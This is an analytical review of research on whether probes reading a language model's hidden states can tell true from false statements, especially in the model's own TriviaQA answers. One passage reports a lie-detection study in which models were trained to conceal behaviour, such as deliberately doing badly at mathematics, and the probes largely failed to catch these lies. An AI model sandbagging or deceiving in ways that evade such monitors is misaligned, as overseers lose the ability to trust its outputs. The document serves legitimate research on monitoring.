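Azaria and Mitchell claimed that a model's hidden states reveal whether a statement is true, both for statements given to the model and for statements it writes. The first claim has held up well. The accuracy on curated statements replicates, and most of it remains when the false statements are plausible, at least for Llama 2-7b.

The second claim, about generated text, has much weaker support. Azaria and Mitchell based it on the 245 sentences, where accuracy was modest until they tuned the threshold. On the TriviaQA answers, OPT probes trained on the True-False dataset reached at most 58 per cent accuracy, even with a tuned threshold. Servedio and colleagues say that their experiment "partially contradicts" the 2023 findings. That seems fair, because the measurements replicate but the conclusion about generated text does not extend to these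 answers.

Training on generated sentences also failed to give the much higher accuracy that Azaria and Mitchell expected. For OPT-6.7b, the model they had in mind, it raised the best average by 0.6 points. But they were thinking of ordinary continuations, and the TriviaQA dataset keeps only questions that the model answers correctly about half the time. Training on generated text might still help with an unfiltered sample of what a model writes.

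The low accuracy matters because Azaria and Mitchell suggested running SAPLMA alongside a language model, so that the model could mark a sentence as false or delete it and write another. If a model wrote 1,000 answers, half of them false, and the probe were 59.4 per cent accurate on both true and false answers, the probe would flag 297 of the 500 false answers and 203 of the 500 true ones. About two in five warnings would be wrong, and the probe would miss about two in five false answers.

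### What remains of Marks and Tegmark's claim

Servedio and colleagues correctly list Marks and Tegmark among the researchers who tested probes on constructed statements without asking whether a model can assess its own claims. But the new experiments do not test Marks and Tegmark's truth direction. They use SAPLMA, which is a nonlinear network, and a poor score for it does not show how a difference-in-means probe would do on the same answers.

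The studies also took hidden states from different tokens. SAPLMA reads the last token, while Marks and Tegmark used the punctuation that ends the statement. When they tried the statement's final word instead, the hidden states sometimes grouped by that word, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. The difference between the studies may be small, because the published examples of generated answers end with a full stop, which would then be the last token. However, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* reports that information about truthfulness is concentrated in specific tokens and that using them makes errors much easier to detect.

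Marks and Tegmark's claim does not cover the TriviaQA answers. They chose simple statements "whose factuality our models are very likely to understand", such as comparisons of two numbers. Servedio and colleagues did almost the opposite and selected questions that the model answers unreliably. Both findings can be true, because a model may represent truth along a line for facts it knows well and have no usable signal for the claims on which it makes mistakes. So the 2025 results are a good reason not to assume that the truth direction will expose a model's own errors.

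### Would larger models do better?

Both models in the 2025 study have about 7 billion parameters, and Servedio and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones might give better results. Marks and Tegmark's evidence supports this. In Llama 2-7b, their smallest model and one of the two used in the later study, hidden states for number comparisons grouped by superficial features such as the word "eighty". The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model, but the 70-billion-parameter model had a common direction for both. So a weak result from a 7-billion-parameter model is roughly what Marks and Tegmark would predict.

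Newer evidence comes from the related problem of lie detection. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Two of the detectors were probes on hidden states. One of these probes was trained on Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts, which the model processed under instructions to be honest or deceptive. The main test used TriviaQA questions that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and then prompted the model either to be honest or to lie.

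All four detectors worked better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's accuracy and a general index of model capability was between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly. The probe trained on the scientific facts had a median balanced accuracy of 84 per cent across the models. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed.)

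This result is not good evidence of how well probes will detect factual errors. A model that lies on instruction has just shown that it can give the right answer, whereas a model that makes an honest mistake may be unable to. The instruction to lie also comes before the answer, so a probe might detect traces of the instruction rather than the falsehood. Cooney and colleagues also trained models with 27 billion parameters to conceal a behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics, and the two probes were much less accurate on these lies, with median balanced accuracies of 52 and 65 per cent. They measured the effect of capability only on prompted lies, so it is still unknown whether trained lies are easier to detect in larger models.

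The way Servedio and colleagues built their datasets also makes it harder to compare models. On the old statements, Llama 2-7b led OPT-6.7b by 11 points, but on the TriviaQA answers it led by only about one. Each model was tested only on questions that it answered correctly about half the time, so a model that can answer more questions was tested on harder ones. A model with 70 billion parameters would also get harder questions, and its probe could score close to 60 per cent even if it detected truth much better than the smaller models' probes on any fixed set of claims.

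## Why accuracy is low on generated claims

Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that a model answers correctly about half the time. This filter, which also makes models hard to compare, may explain much of the low accuracy because it removes a cue that probes can otherwise use. Accuracy may also be low because the probe reads one token of an answer without its question, and because another language model supplied the labels. Models may also encode truth differently in quiz answers than in template statements.

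Probes trained on the True-False dataset do badly on generated answers, and training them on generated answers instead hardly helps. A full explanation has to cover both results.

### Questions that the model half knows

On an ordinary set of questions, a probe that detects only whether the model knows much about the subject of a sentence would look like a truth detector, because models tend to be right about familiar subjects and wrong about obscure ones. The filter removes this correlation. If five of the ten answers to a question are true, a probe that gives all ten the same score gets five right, whatever the threshold, so its accuracy on the whole dataset would be 50 per cent.

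There is evidence that probes rely on such a signal. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether its answer is true. They turned 12,293 facts from the database Wikidata into sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and recorded one completion of each from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama completed 3,506 of them correctly.

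They then sorted the errors by how much each depended on the subject's name. They blocked the model's attention to the name (attention is the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones) and measured how much the predicted probabilities shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated. Completing the Obama sentence with "Chicago" is an example, since the two names often occur together in training text. They called the remaining errors unassociated, such as when a model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston guesses that she was born in Portland. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

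A linear probe on the last token's hidden state separated Llama's unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.93, but its associated errors with an AUC of only 0.69. For Mistral, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. Cheang and colleagues also ranked Llama's answers by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, which contain no information about the answer. This ranking gave an AUC of 0.87 on the unassociated errors and 0.48 on the associated ones. So a high AUC on unassociated errors is weak evidence that a probe detects truth.

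Fine-tuning did not separate associated errors from correct answers either. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82 per cent of new questions of that kind. But it declined 28 per cent of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as the rate for questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5 per cent).

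Part of this result follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the subject at least as much as a typical correct answer does, so some internal similarity to correct answers is guaranteed. They acknowledge this, but found the same similarity when they altered the hidden states directly instead of blocking attention. The probes also beat chance on associated errors, so recall does not account for everything in the hidden states.

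Applying this to the TriviaQA answers is an inference, because Cheang and colleagues recorded one answer per question and did not test Servedio and colleagues' datasets. But many of the false TriviaQA answers look like associated errors. For example, Lancelot is closely linked to Guinevere, and cow's milk to cheese.

The opposite filter produces much higher scores. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) sampled five answers to each TriviaQA question and kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. A probe could do very well on these questions by detecting only whether the model knew the subject. Their linear probes reached an AUC of 0.92 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.95 on Llama 3.3 70B. On the 8B model, the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty,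 reached a slightly higher AUC of 0.94.

Obeso and colleagues focused on long answers. They prompted models for detailed text on subjects such as medicine, law and famous people, and had Claude Sonnet 4 check the names, dates and citations by searching the web. On 1,000 test prompts, linear probes separated supported from unsupported items with an AUC of 0.85 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.87 for the 70-billion. They used one response per prompt and did not select prompts for mixed results, so errors about obscure subjects stayed in the test.

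The table puts these results on a common scale. The accuracies derived from AUC are rough conversions that assume a balanced test set, the best threshold, and normally distributed scores with equal variance for true and false items.

| Test | Model | Selection | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servedio and colleagues, TriviaQA | Llama 2-7b | About half of each question's answers correct | – | 59% (measured) |
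| Cheang and colleagues, associated errors | Mistral 7B | Errors that depend on the subject | 0.63 | about 59% |
| Cheang and colleagues, associated errors | Llama 3 8B | Errors that depend on the subject | 0.69 | about 64% |
| Obeso and colleagues, long answers | Llama 3.1 8B | None by correctness | 0.85 | about 77% |
| Obeso and colleagues, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | All five answers correct or all five wrong | 0.92 | about 84% |
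| Cheang and colleagues, unassociated errors | Llama 3 8B | Errors that depend little on the subject | 0.93 | about 85% |

The pattern fits the explanation well, but the studies differ in more than selection. Obeso and colleagues used newer models, trained on about 25,000 labelled responses and read the hidden states of the answer itself. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports contrary evidence from long text, where signals such as output probability and entropy did no better than guessing at separating correct from incorrect claims. But these signals measure a model's confidence in its next word, so the result does not directly contradict the success of probes on hidden states.

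The closest comparison within one model comes from OPT-6.7b. The 245 sentences it wrote for Azaria and Mitchell passed through no such filter, and the same kind of probe, with tuned thresholds, reached 73 per cent accuracy on them. On OPT's TriviaQA answers, it reached at most 58 per cent. Here too, the filter is not the only difference, because OPT always chose the most probable word in the 245 sentences but sampled its TriviaQA answers.

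The best objection to this explanation is the probes' accuracy on the curated statements. In those statements, too, the same city or element appears in both a true sentence and a false one, so a probe that detected only familiarity with the subject would score about 50 per cent. Llama probes did much better than that, even on the plausible statements, so hidden states must carry some information about whether the subject and the value belong together.

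This objection can be answered if that information is available mainly for facts the model has learned well, because the filter removes those facts too. A model that names Arthur five times and someone else five times may have no settled fact to compare a sentence with. The filter would then make familiarity useless as a cue and leave only facts for which a real truth signal is likely to be weak. Both effects would also apply to probes trained on generated answers, so this explanation covers both results.

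### One token, without the question

SAPLMA reads the hidden state at a sentence's last token. This suits the template statements, where the part that makes the statement true or false usually comes at the end, as in "Tantalum has the symbol Ta". In generated answers, that part can come anywhere. For example, the answer "Arthur" comes last in "Guinevere was married to Arthur" but first in "Arthur was married to Guinevere".

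Obeso and colleagues designed their method around the finding in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that the signal is concentrated in certain tokens. They score each name or date by its highest-scoring token. If a model writes "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, the error may be only in the final digits, so the training rewards a probe for scoring at least one token in the phrase highly. Their main results all use this scoring, so we can't tell from them how much it helps.

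Which token the probe reads matters more when the question is left out. "Lancelot was married to Guinevere" contains nothing false until its last word when read on its own, but its first word is already wrong if the sentence answers a question about Guinevere's husband. The model generated the sentence with that question in its context, so a probe given only the answer reads different hidden states from those the model had during generation.

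In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of probe on curated statements, many of them from the two 2023 studies. They tested the probes on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA questions, keeping the question with each answer. They sampled 20 answers per question and did not limit the test to questions with both correct and incorrect answers. In the experiment with a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two groups by the widest gap), 55.3 per cent of all the answers were correct. The probe classified 80.3 per cent of them as true, and 64.1 per cent of those were correct.

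The other results can be calculated from these three figures. The probe accepted 93 per cent of the correct answers but rejected only 35 per cent of the wrong ones, for an overall accuracy of 67 per cent. Calling every answer correct would have scored 55 per cent. With correct and wrong answers weighted equally, the probe would score 64 per cent, about five points above the best result on the half-right questions. So the improvement is modest even with the question present, a newer model and no filter. A higher threshold might have helped, since the probe accepted so many wrong answers.

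Bao and colleagues also found that probes generally improved when the prompt included worked examples. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, giving wrong answers in three of the five examples made almost no difference. This suggests that the examples help by showing the model what kind of task it is doing, and that the probe still classifies the final answer. The model lacks this information about the task when it sees an answer without its question.

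However, the missing question does not easily explain some of the published errors. "Roquefort cheese is made from cow's milk" is a complete claim, and the word that makes it false is close to the end, yet the probe classified it as true. Reading a single token does not by itself prevent a probe from working, because SAPLMA also does so on the curated statements. The missing question probably lowers accuracy somewhat, but nobody has measured how much by testing the same answers with and without it.

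### Errors in the labels

GPT-4o mini labelled the generated answers at temperature 1, so the same answer might get different labels on different runs. If many labels are wrong, a good probe will appear to make mistakes. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is a, a share e of the test labels is wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the probe's own. The probe agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

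$$A = a(1-e) + (1-a)e, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e = \frac{a-A}{2a-1}$$

For a probe that is really 80 per cent accurate to score 59.4 per cent, the error rate would have to be

$$e = \frac{0.80-0.594}{2(0.80)-1} = \frac{0.206}{0.60} \approx 0.34$$

About one label in three would have to be wrong. The next table shows what smaller error rates would imply.

| Share of wrong labels | True accuracy behind a measured 59.4% |
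|---|---|
| 0% | 59.4% |
| 5% | 60.4% |
| 10% | 61.8% |
| 16% | 63.8% |
| 20% | 65.7% |
| 34% | about 80% |

An error rate of 34 per cent is implausible for a judge that is given the reference answer. Obeso and colleagues' annotator had a harder task because it had to find the evidence itself, yet a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 84 per cent of them. When Obeso and colleagues inserted errors into text based on Wikipedia, the annotator caught 81 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged items. Their probes still reached an AUC above 0.85 with labels of this quality. The same rate of labelling errors in TriviaQA would lower measured accuracy by only about four points.

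The filter could increase the share of wrong labels by favouring questions on which the judge is inconsistent. If a model gave ten correct answers and the judge mislabelled each with a probability of 5 per cent, the chance of exactly five wrong labels would be about 6 in 100,000, so occasional errors would let almost no such questions through. If the question were ambiguous and the judge in effect labelled each answer at random, the chance of an even split would be about one in four. But ambiguous questions would have to supply more than two-thirds of the sentences to produce an error rate of 34 per cent.

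Label errors may not be random, and they would raise the measured accuracy if the judge and the probe tended to accept the same plausible falsehoods. Errors in the training labels are also unlikely to be the main problem, because probes trained on the True-False dataset, whose labels come mostly from tables, did about as well on the TriviaQA answers. Checking the labels more thoroughly is therefore unlikely to raise accuracy from 59 to 80 per cent.

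### Different directions for different tasks

The remaining possibility is that models do represent truth, but differently for different tasks. A probe trained on template statements would then find a direction that is of little use for judging whether quiz answers are true.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes on answers to seven sets of questions, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Their main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B, and results for two other models were similar. Each probe worked best on the task it was trained on, and most lost much of their accuracy on other tasks. The exceptions were the probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which mainly require recall of facts. Each of these probes also worked on answers to the other two sets.

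To see why, they compared the directions the probes had learned. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs had a similarity below 0.5, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions had one above 0.7. Probes with more similar directions transferred better to each other's tasks, with a correlation of 0.59. Training on all the other tasks together did not close the gap, and neither did searching for the best combination of their directions.

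"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for these results. The hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a similarity of 0.3 or 0.4 would indicate substantial overlap. Azizian and colleagues also used logistic regression, which Marks and Tegmark warned can tilt a probe's direction. That tilt could give two probes quite different directions even if the model had a single direction for both tasks.

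Other studies found a similar sensitivity to the training data. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues tested probes on tasks in which a model has to stick to the information it is given. Their examples included errors the model had made and errors people had edited in. The probes detected errors reliably on the kind of data they had been trained on, but they transferred poorly from one task to another and from edited errors to the model's own.

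Bao and colleagues are more optimistic about transfer. Their probes, trained on curated statements, did better than chance on exam questions, trivia and summaries written by Llama 3.1 8B or supplied to it. On MMLU they even did better than probes trained on other MMLU questions. But Bao and colleagues count any AUC above 0.5 as successful transfer, a low standard. They also found that transfer depends on the model. In Llama 2-7b, one of the two models that Servedio and colleagues tested, true and false statements separated clearly for only one of six topics, translations from Spanish. Probes trained on plain statements in that model failed on the negated versions for all six topics.

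Task-specific directions could explain why probes trained on the True-False dataset do badly on quiz answers, but not why training on quiz answers fails to help. If the model had a separate truth direction for quiz answers, a probe trained on thousands of them should find it, just as the probes of Azizian and colleagues and of CH-Wang and colleagues did well on their own tasks. Yet accuracy stayed below 60 per cent when probes trained on one quiz website were tested on another, a much smaller change than moving from TriviaQA to Natural Questions. The filter explains this more easily, because it applied to both the training and test answers.
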